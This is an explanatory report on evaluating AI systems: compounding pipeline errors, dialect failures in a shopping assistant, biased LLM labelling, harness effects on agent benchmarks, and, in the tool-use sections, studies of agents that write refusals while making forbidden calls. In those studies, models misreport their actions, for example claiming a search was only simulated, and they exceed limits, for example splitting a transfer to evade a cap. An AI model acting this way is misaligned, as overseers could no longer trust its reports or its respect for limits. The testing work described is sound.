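Testers can estimate how well a whole system should work by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results, but this assumes that the stages' errors are independent. If they are, and three stages are each right 95% of the time, all three are right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or 86%.

Errors are rarely independent. The pipeline is right 95% of the time if all three stages fail on the same difficult questions, and 85% of the time if their failures never overlap. Both figures depend on each stage still scoring 95% inside the pipeline. Engineers often test a stage on clean inputs, and it may do worse on the previous stage's actual output. If the last two stages each manage only 85% on those inputs, the pipeline's score falls to about 69%. A later stage can also raise the score by repairing an earlier error, for instance when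 the model ignores an irrelevant page.

Errors can also fall mostly on particular customers. Harvey and colleagues tested this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by typing 720 prompts into the Amazon app. They took Amazon's published example questions and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five other dialects of English. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors.

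When a question about a specific product contained the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it was wrong in 25 of 36 (69%). Leaving out the verb is common in African American English and Singaporean English. In those 25 cases Rufus searched for other products instead of answering, so the customer would have received a list of products even if every later stage had worked correctly. The combined error rate of 22% hides the difference between the two groups of questions.

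The 36 prompts included the same questions with different punctuation and typing errors, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent tests. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. The researchers point out that their evidence concerns program-generated text in these dialects, not the people who speak them.

They also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether a reply asked for clarification or said it didn't know something. But the copy had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct. A tester who used only the copy would have missed the failure with "to be".

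Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way components affect one another through their inputs and outputs, so that their combined effects can grow, shrink or cancel out. They borrow a comparison with blended soup. A cook can't easily remove one ingredient, as they could from a salad, and sometimes only the combination tastes wrong. An audit of Amazon's Rufus suggests that the effects of components can sometimes be partly separated, since it traced most of one failure to a missing verb without inside access. But the audit could not establish whether the language model or some other component had triggered the product search, and only Amazon could run the swap test that would show this.

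### The same information in different prompts

The shop might put a fact about the customer in the system prompt, or the customer might mention it in a message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the placement matters, using six 2024 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They put the user's demographic group, one of 50, in either the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or the user's message ("I am..."), then asked each model to describe all 50 groups.

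A classifier scored each description from 0 to 1 for negative sentiment. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all the groups. A model that described each group the same way to every audience would score zero. In five of the six models, the average range was wider when the identity was in the system prompt, with increases from 0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference.

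For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave the same identity, it described centrists as people who draw on ideas from both left and right. The researchers also gave the models 40 scenarios, each with four cases to rank by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. In five of the six models, an identity in the system prompt changed the ranking more than an identity in the user's message did.

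However, the two versions also differed in wording. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. That instruction alone could explain much of the slant in the descriptions, and it might also explain why some of the smaller models began to write as if they belonged to the group. Position may well matter too, because companies train models to give system prompts priority, but we can't tell from this experiment how much. A proper swap test would put exactly the same words in both places.

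The problem is harder in a commercial product, where the model's provider, a chatbot supplier and the shop may each add instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that each organisation can see only its own instructions. Suppose the chatbot offers worse refunds to older customers. The shop can delete its own prompt and test again. If the bias disappears, the shop's prompt contributed to it, but perhaps only in combination with an instruction from the supplier. If the bias remains, it could come from the supplier's prompt, the provider's prompt or the model's weights. To find the source, the companies would have to share their prompts or run the tests together.

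### Models that label data for researchers

A research study can also be a pipeline. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label thousands of texts, for instance by political position, and then feed the labels into a statistical test. A reader of the finished paper sees only the result of that test.

Label accuracy is a poor guide to whether the result is right. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 300 of each party's sentences are really right-wing. A model labels 95% of the 2,000 sentences correctly. If its 100 errors fall evenly on both parties, the totals stay about equal. If all 100 errors are sentences from one party wrongly labelled as right-wing, the totals become 400 and 300, and a standard test shows a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives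 the same warning about models with 95% accuracy.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with the model's, and treated the human result as correct. Their overall error rate is

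risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses with no real effect, and the other two rates cover hypotheses with a real effect, so dividing the sum of the three rates by two gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of 31%. The smallest models reached 50%, only slightly better than the 53% expected from random labels.

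Some of these errors are near misses, where the two results hardly differ. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, that counts as a false positive. False positives reached almost 70% when the p-value from human labels was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But errors were also common well away from the threshold, and good labels did not prevent them. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

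A dishonest researcher could usually get a false positive by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a significant result. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time by chance. With only the seven best models, the share of these hypotheses with a false positive was still 69.7%. More troublingly, for 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination among all 18 models produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

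Honest researchers can run into the same problem when they change models. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some models are too lenient when they label harmful content and others label too many political opinions as neutral, so switching models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can also lead to different scientific conclusions. Researchers may even switch models without knowing it, if a provider updates the model behind an API name.

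Baumann and colleagues found that using just 100 human labels, and no model labels, kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. But a sample that small misses many real effects, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of error of about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label brought false positives down to the normal level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. GPT-4o was among the best models in the study, and current ones may do better.

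Researchers can at least be open about their choice of model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues advise them to register their combinations before seeing any results, and to report the results of every combination. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends a swap test, in which researchers compare several models on the same texts, then several prompts with the same model, then repeated runs of the same model and prompt. If the conclusion holds across all three, it probably doesn't depend on one lucky configuration, but models that share a bias could still all be wrong, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal.

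## Testing what a model does with tools, not only what it says

If a shop's bot can pay refunds, checking its replies is not enough. Suppose a customer asks for a $400 refund on a $40 kettle. The bot could reply that it can't do that and still send the $400, because its reply and its instructions to the refund software are separate outputs. Anyone reading only the chat would conclude that it refused.

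### How a tool call works

The shop's software sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. The model can only request that a tool be used, such as "issue_refund" for a certain order and amount, and the shop's software carries out the request. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the exchange as a multi-step conversation between the application and the model.

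According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* page, each tool call in Claude's response has an identifier, the tool's name and the inputs. The response can also contain text, which is separate from the call. If a shop's software acts on the call without reading the text, and the model writes "I can't refund $400" beside a call that refunds $400, the refund goes through unless another check stops it.

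A tester therefore needs an ordered log of every call, with its inputs, its result and the surrounding text. Calls are easiest to log when the tool runs in the shop's own software. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* page explains that other tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished before the developer sees the response. The log should also separate attempts from results, because the model still attempted the $400 refund even if the payment system rejected it and the shop lost nothing.

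### Setting up the test

The tester starts with requests that the bot should refuse and sends each one twice in the same words, once in a plain chat and once with the refund tools available, so that only the tools differ. A program then checks every call against fixed rules the tester wrote beforehand. For the shop, these might flag any refund that is larger than the price paid or has no valid order number. These rules always give the same verdict on the same log, whereas an LLM judge may not.

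The tester also needs legitimate requests, such as one for a $40 refund that the customer is owed. If the rules flag the bot's calls on these requests, the rules are raising false alarms. If the bot makes no calls at all, it may be safe only because it isn't doing its job.

Some violations show up only across a whole conversation. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a flight-booking agent against 20 rules. One rule requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before booking, so an agent that books the right flight and writes a harmless reply still breaks the rule if it didn't ask first. The researchers trained a small language model to play customers and look for violations. Across 50 conversations, the best version of this model got the agent to break 12 of the 20 rules, compared with 7 for a larger model without this training.

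### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models refuse a request in words but carry it out anyway. In February 2026 they gave six leading models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceutical research. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, most of which used a trick such as a false claim of authority, and two legitimate ones. The researchers varied the system prompt, whether the request named a tool, and whether software blocked forbidden tool calls. They collected 17,420 usable runs for about $120.

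Every harmful run falls into one of four categories. The table shows their shares (%) under an ordinary system prompt, with the "neither" column as the remainder after the other three. The last column shows how often models made no forbidden call when the system prompt also told them to check that each action was authorised.

| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call, but a refusal in text | Forbidden call, and personal data in text | Forbidden call, neither | No forbidden call, with safety instructions |
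|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 46 | 2 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 48 | 15 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 42 | 33 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 46 | 16 | 64 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 57 | 13 | 60 |

In most failures, the model openly made the forbidden call and passed on the data. Refusing in text while making the call was rarer, but all six models did it, GPT-5.2 most often. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude did so in 7% of its text refusals. Even with the safety instructions, the six models refused in text while making a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with those instructions.

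Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal on the final message, after all tool calls had ended, so a model that looked up a record and then declined to reveal it counts as having refused in text but acted anyway. The lookup may still be a violation, but the model did refuse to share the data.

Blocking causes a larger problem. In a third of the runs, software stopped each forbidden call and told the model so. A model that then wrote "I can't access those records" may have been reporting the block rather than refusing. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 cases in which a model both refused and acted. Of these, 511 came from the runs without blocking, so the third with blocking supplied about half. The runs without blocking give a cleaner estimate of about 6%.

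The researchers also report that blocking did not detectably deter models from attempting forbidden calls. Their design could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned about the block only after its first forbidden call, when the run already counted as unsafe. Blocking did work as a barrier, cutting the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points under the ordinary system prompt.

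On legitimate requests, the rules flagged 147 of 3,887 runs (3.8%), and 92 of these came from DeepSeek. In one of those 92, the user asked for a single logging setting. DeepSeek retrieved it, then called the tool again and retrieved the entire configuration. This counts as a false alarm because the request was innocent, but a company would probably want to know about the second call.

### The same request with and without tools

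Eight months later, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs of matched requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request has three versions: a chat version without tools, an ordinary version with five tools, and a version that adds pressure to break the rules. The researchers gave the 384 harmful triples to five open-weight models.

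Twenty fixed rules checked the tool calls. One type flags calls that request protected data, and another flags approval fields that are empty or contain something like "skip_approval". Depending on the model, the rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat reply was a refusal, and a second model agreed with it on 97.4% of 538 sampled replies.

One prompt asked for a patient's full record "quietly", without an access request. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it couldn't do this and asked for the patient's ID. In the same response, it called the record tool with a made-up ID, 12345, and requested protected health information. In another run, it wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not carry it out, but the log contained the real call.

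The study's main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

Δ = (number refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (number refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). With the ordinary tool prompts, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so Δ is 52%. Δ excludes the other 95 requests, so a model can't score badly merely because it seldom refuses in chat.

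| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat (Δ) | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's published rates and does not appear in the paper itself. Qwen made unsafe calls on about 209 requests in all, which leaves 59 among the 95 it had not refused.

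Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts. This is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refuse almost equally often in chat but Qwen's divergence is more than twice as high. But a refusal in chat does give some indication of how the same model will act on that request, because each of the five models made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others.

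Adding pressure raised divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but didn't raise it for the other three. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered divergence for every model, though very unevenly. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

### When a low rate of unsafe calls means little

Command R looks like the safest of the five models, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The rate of unsafe calls is a product:

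P(unsafe call) = P(any call) × P(unsafe, given a call)

For Command R this is 11% × 100% = 11%. But it also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low rate therefore probably reflects a general tendency not to use tools, and a developer who corrected that tendency might get many more unsafe calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira similarly argue that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. Claude used no tool in 74% of harmful runs under the ordinary prompt, and among runs with at least one call, all six models they tested avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The second comparison may understate Claude's performance, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request and the comparison excludes those runs. Measuring how often a model uses tools on benign requests would better distinguish caution from a general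 reluctance to use tools.

A model can also do harm without calling a tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches web pages. They sent 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. Mistral 7B called the tool on only 7.8% of them but gave harmful answers from its own knowledge on another 59.5%, so a test that measured only tool calls would have missed most of the harm.

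### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers computed inside the network, to look for the cause of the gap. They recorded the activations just before the model began replying to each chat prompt. They averaged these separately for harmful and benign prompts, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. Researchers call the result a refusal direction.

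Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, −2) for benign ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A chat request with activations (4, 1) then has a refusal signal of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If the matching request with tools has activations (3, 0), its signal is 1.8.

The average signal on harmful requests was weaker with tools than without in four of the five models. Llama, the fifth, showed no clear difference. In all five, a weak signal helped predict unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call is compared with a run without one, both chosen at random, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

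To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it to its level in the matching chat. In the example, they would raise 1.8 back to 3.2 and change nothing else. This stopped 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. Mostly, the model made no call instead of a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

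The results for Gemma and Command R rest on only about 40 unsafe calls each. Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main test but on 45% to 61% in the experiments on its activations, so the two are hard to relate. The direction also may not represent refusal at all. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less often in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The researchers calculated the direction from harmful and benign requests rather than refused and answered ones, so in some models it may partly represent harmfulness.

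### Does refusal in text govern tool use?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls by partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Nawal and colleagues tested how separate the two are and found that models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made on harmful requests, which confirms that a model's words and tool calls can conflict. However, the calls fetched web pages, a mild action that some models might take before deciding whether to help.

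The researchers then calculated a refusal direction from refused and answered requests, and shifted the models' activations along it. This changed how often four of the seven models called the tool. The changes ranged from a fall of 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo to a rise of 12 points in Qwen2.5. They chose the size of the shift separately for each model, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare between models.

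Training gave clearer evidence of a link between refusing in text and refusing to make harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three still used the tool on at least 95% of benign requests. The other four models no longer used the tool normally after training, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. Each model had only one training run.

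Text refusal and tool use are therefore linked in at least some models, but too loosely for a tester to infer one from the other. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026), which scores actions and refusals separately, also reports that a model that refuses often may still make tool calls.

### How much of the gap comes from wording

The tool prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* name specific tools, and the matching chat prompts don't mention tools. Qwen's 52% therefore combines the effect of having tools with the effect of different wording. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

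Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, answer part of this objection. They kept the text of each harmful request the same and changed only the tools and the instructions around it. Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points in all eight open-weight models they tested. Showing the models the tools but telling them to reply in prose still lowered refusals by 6 to 39 points. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% with the tools shown, and 10% with the tools and instructions to use them.

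The models still represented the requests as harmful when they had tools. A direction calculated from chat prompts could usually separate harmful requests from benign ones in the tool setting too. But at the same strength of this harm signal, models refused less often with tools, especially when the signal was fairly weak. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM judge scored the chat replies, while a program checked the tool runs for specific calls.

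Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used the same prompts in chat and with tools, in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules in chat, but with tools it broke them in 63% of the plain scenarios. In one example, the user requests a $2,000 transfer, which the model refuses in chat. With tools, it splits the payment into two $1,000 transfers in a version of the bank that lets violations through, and tries to send the full $2,000 in a version that blocks them.

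The chat refusal is weak evidence of safety, because a model without a transfer tool can't send money. The two tool runs are also puzzling, because the model's first call should have been the same in both. They used the same prompt and a temperature of zero, and the model had no information yet about whether the bank would block anything.

These studies also don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse in words and act anyway. Three of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text* date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. All five ran in a very simple harness, with no memory or planning, and their tool calls were never executed. A model that saw the results might have stopped after an error, or gone on to do something worse. *Mind the GAP* tested stronger models and let them continue for up to ten rounds, but its simulated tools returned data without checking who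 had requested it.

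## Separating the model from the software around it in agent tests

An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that runs the model. A different harness can change how many tasks the agent completes, how much it costs and perhaps how often it makes unsafe tool calls, even if the model stays the same. Scores are often published under the model's name alone, so readers may credit the model for the harness's effect.

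### What the harness does in one run

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to find out why its refund software sometimes pays customers twice. The harness adds instructions and a list of tools to the request. When the model makes a tool call, perhaps to search the code for "issue_refund", the harness checks that the call is allowed, runs the search and shortens the result if it is very long. It then sends the whole history back to the model for the next step.

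This loop may run a hundred times. If the history outgrows the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the harness either summarises the older part or ends the run. The harness also retries failed calls, enforces time limits and sends the finished code to the grader.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write one step of the loop as

c = C(s),  a ~ π(· | c),  (o, s′) ~ U(s, a)

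Here s is the current state, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. The harness uses a procedure C to build the context c, which is the model's only input. The model supplies only π, the probabilities used to sample its response a. The harness then uses U to carry out the response, collect the result o and update the state to s′. A third procedure determines whether to stop.

Harnesses carry out these steps very differently. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how many tokens of instructions and tool descriptions three coding harnesses send with every step. Claude Code sends 16,600, OpenCode sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, sends 800.

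In extreme cases, the harness handles all the difficult parts of a task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents extract trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and got perfect scores. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 40%, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The original scores were accurate for each model combined with the harness, but they couldn't be used to compare the models.

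### The case that the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models does. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro (programming tasks from real software projects) in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models in SEAL were only 4.9 points apart. These figures come from the leaderboard of a vendor, Morph, not from a controlled experiment.

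The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the same models in several harnesses. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 percentage points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5's difference of 17 tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

For their own experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming tasks, and averaged two runs of each model-harness pair.

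| Model | Minimal harness (%) | Improved harness (%) | Full harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, but changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

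The design made a high ratio likely because the researchers picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ, from one with no retries or checks to one with plenty of both. They don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine possible comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

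### The case that it mostly changes the cost

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three existing harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance. (The paper's failure counts give slightly different totals, with a largest gap of 10 points.) But the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness.

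That ratio is probably much too high, because Goose's token count looks implausibly low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of tasks. That is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent's fixed instructions are longer than that. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out most of the text the harness resends each turn.

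The strongest evidence that the harness has a small effect on scores comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling's varied more, with 84.1% in a harness called Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

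Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. Most of the rest is variation between individual attempts. The harness and model shares are small because the calculation covers every single pass or failure, and some tasks are much harder than others. A small share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the choice of harness or model is unimportant.

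### Putting the two experiments on one scale

Averaging over tasks first makes the experiments comparable. Each average score then splits into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average over all harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is how far a harness's average over all models lies from it. The interaction is whatever remains of a score after accounting for the overall average and these two effects. In the table above, the overall average is 58.1, GLM-5.1 is 0.1 above it and the full harness is 5.1 above it. That predicts 63.2 for GLM-5.1 in the full harness. It scored 65.5, so the interaction is about 2.3 points in its favour.

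Squaring each kind of effect and adding the squares over all nine pairs gives its share of the total variation. These are the shares calculated from both experiments' published scores.

| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% | 57.2–59.0% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% | 88.5–97.1% |

The two experiments give opposite answers, but their choices of models and harnesses explain much of the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared similar models in deliberately unequal harnesses. Dan and colleagues compared less similar models in three working products, and two of their models scored so close to 100% that no harness could have raised their scores much.

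Wang, Zhao and Ding got a result in between. They ran five open-weight models in five existing harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, so they could separately measure the variation between identical runs. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

Results from a single benchmark can support either the view that the model affects scores more or the view that the harness does. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in the same five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Scores typically spanned 47.9 points between models and 8.3 points between harnesses. Among the five best models, the spans were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Selecting the five best narrows the gap between models, but people choosing an agent often consider only the best models. GPT-6 Astra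 came first in two harnesses, Claude Fable 5.2 in two and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, which came third on average.

The benefit of a more elaborate harness may also depend on the kind of task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of ten models, in which stronger models gained less from such a harness than weaker ones did when repairing reported bugs, but more on open-ended programming.

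### What an identical rerun does to the score

In a small test, differences between harnesses can look large by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each task was worth 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in one harness and six in another, so its scores were 66.7% and 40%.

The researchers then reran one of the other combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first of those harnesses, without changing anything. It solved 11 tasks (73.3%) the first time and 13 (86.7%) the second, so two tasks going from fail to pass raised the score by 13 points.

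GPT-4o's drop is twice as large, but it is still weak evidence. Its outcome differed between the two harnesses on eight tasks, six in favour of the first and two in favour of the second. If neither harness were better, each of the eight would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven has a probability of

2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight heads in eight flips. The calculation leaves out the seven tasks that had the same result in both harnesses.

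In a study centred on reruns, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Repeating an identical run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

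Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. In the first set of runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second set, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when they combined the two sets. Someone who had run only the second set would have reported a harness effect.

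*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, also found that average harness effects were about as small as the differences between reruns. The harness effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

A rough formula gives the smallest difference that a paired test will detect four times in five:

difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

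where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of them whose outcome differs between two runs. With 445 tasks and d at 13%, this gives 4.8 points, in line with Liu and Han's own estimate of about 5. With 45 tasks, only about six outcomes will differ, too few for the formula. Even if all six favoured the same harness, the p-value would be 0.03, and if five did, it would be 0.22.

Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises its harness as 2.4 points better than Claude Code with the same model. By this formula, reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 1,800 pairs of attempts.

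### Harness effects that are probably real

Some differences are too large or too consistent to be rerun noise. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han searched the logs for the reason and found that Qwen often hit the limit that providers and harnesses set on the length of a single response. This happened in 52 attempts with Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, so 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed.

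The cut-off responses may explain only part of the deficit. When the researchers raised OpenCode's limit and reran 73 affected tasks twice, it passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. This gain of six or seven tasks per run adds about 1.5 points over the full set and could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

The same harness can also help another model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the other 445 tasks, their scores differed by less than 2 points. A company that chose OpenCode based on DeepSeek's results on hard tasks might gain little on easier ones, and lose several points if it switched to Qwen.

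*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three fuller harnesses with mini-SWE-agent on 58 series of coding requests. None of the three improved the results of any of the four models. Most of the differences could have been due to chance, but GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, than in mini-SWE-agent.

Other large gaps come from how well testers connected a harness to the benchmark. The code that passes tasks and results between the two is called an adapter. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score would probably blame the harness or the model.

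A harness feature may also matter only when the model is working within tight limits. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the harness shortened old tool results as the history grew. This roughly doubled a measure of successful repairs when the context window was small and had almost no effect when it was large.

### Whether a ranking of models carries over

A harness that adds five points to every model's score doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when a harness helps some models more than others, which is the interaction in the calculation above.

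In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how well model rankings in one harness match those in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they use websites. The estimates are very uncertain because most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. But the 95% intervals for these two benchmarks don't overlap, since the one for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58 and the one for CORE-Bench Hard starts at 0.63.

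The leaderboard's ranking of complete systems, meaning particular pairs of model and harness, was much more reliable (0.94 to 0.99) than its ranking of the models themselves (0.15 to 0.84). Someone buying one of the tested systems can mostly trust the order, but someone who plans to put the top model in a different harness often can't.

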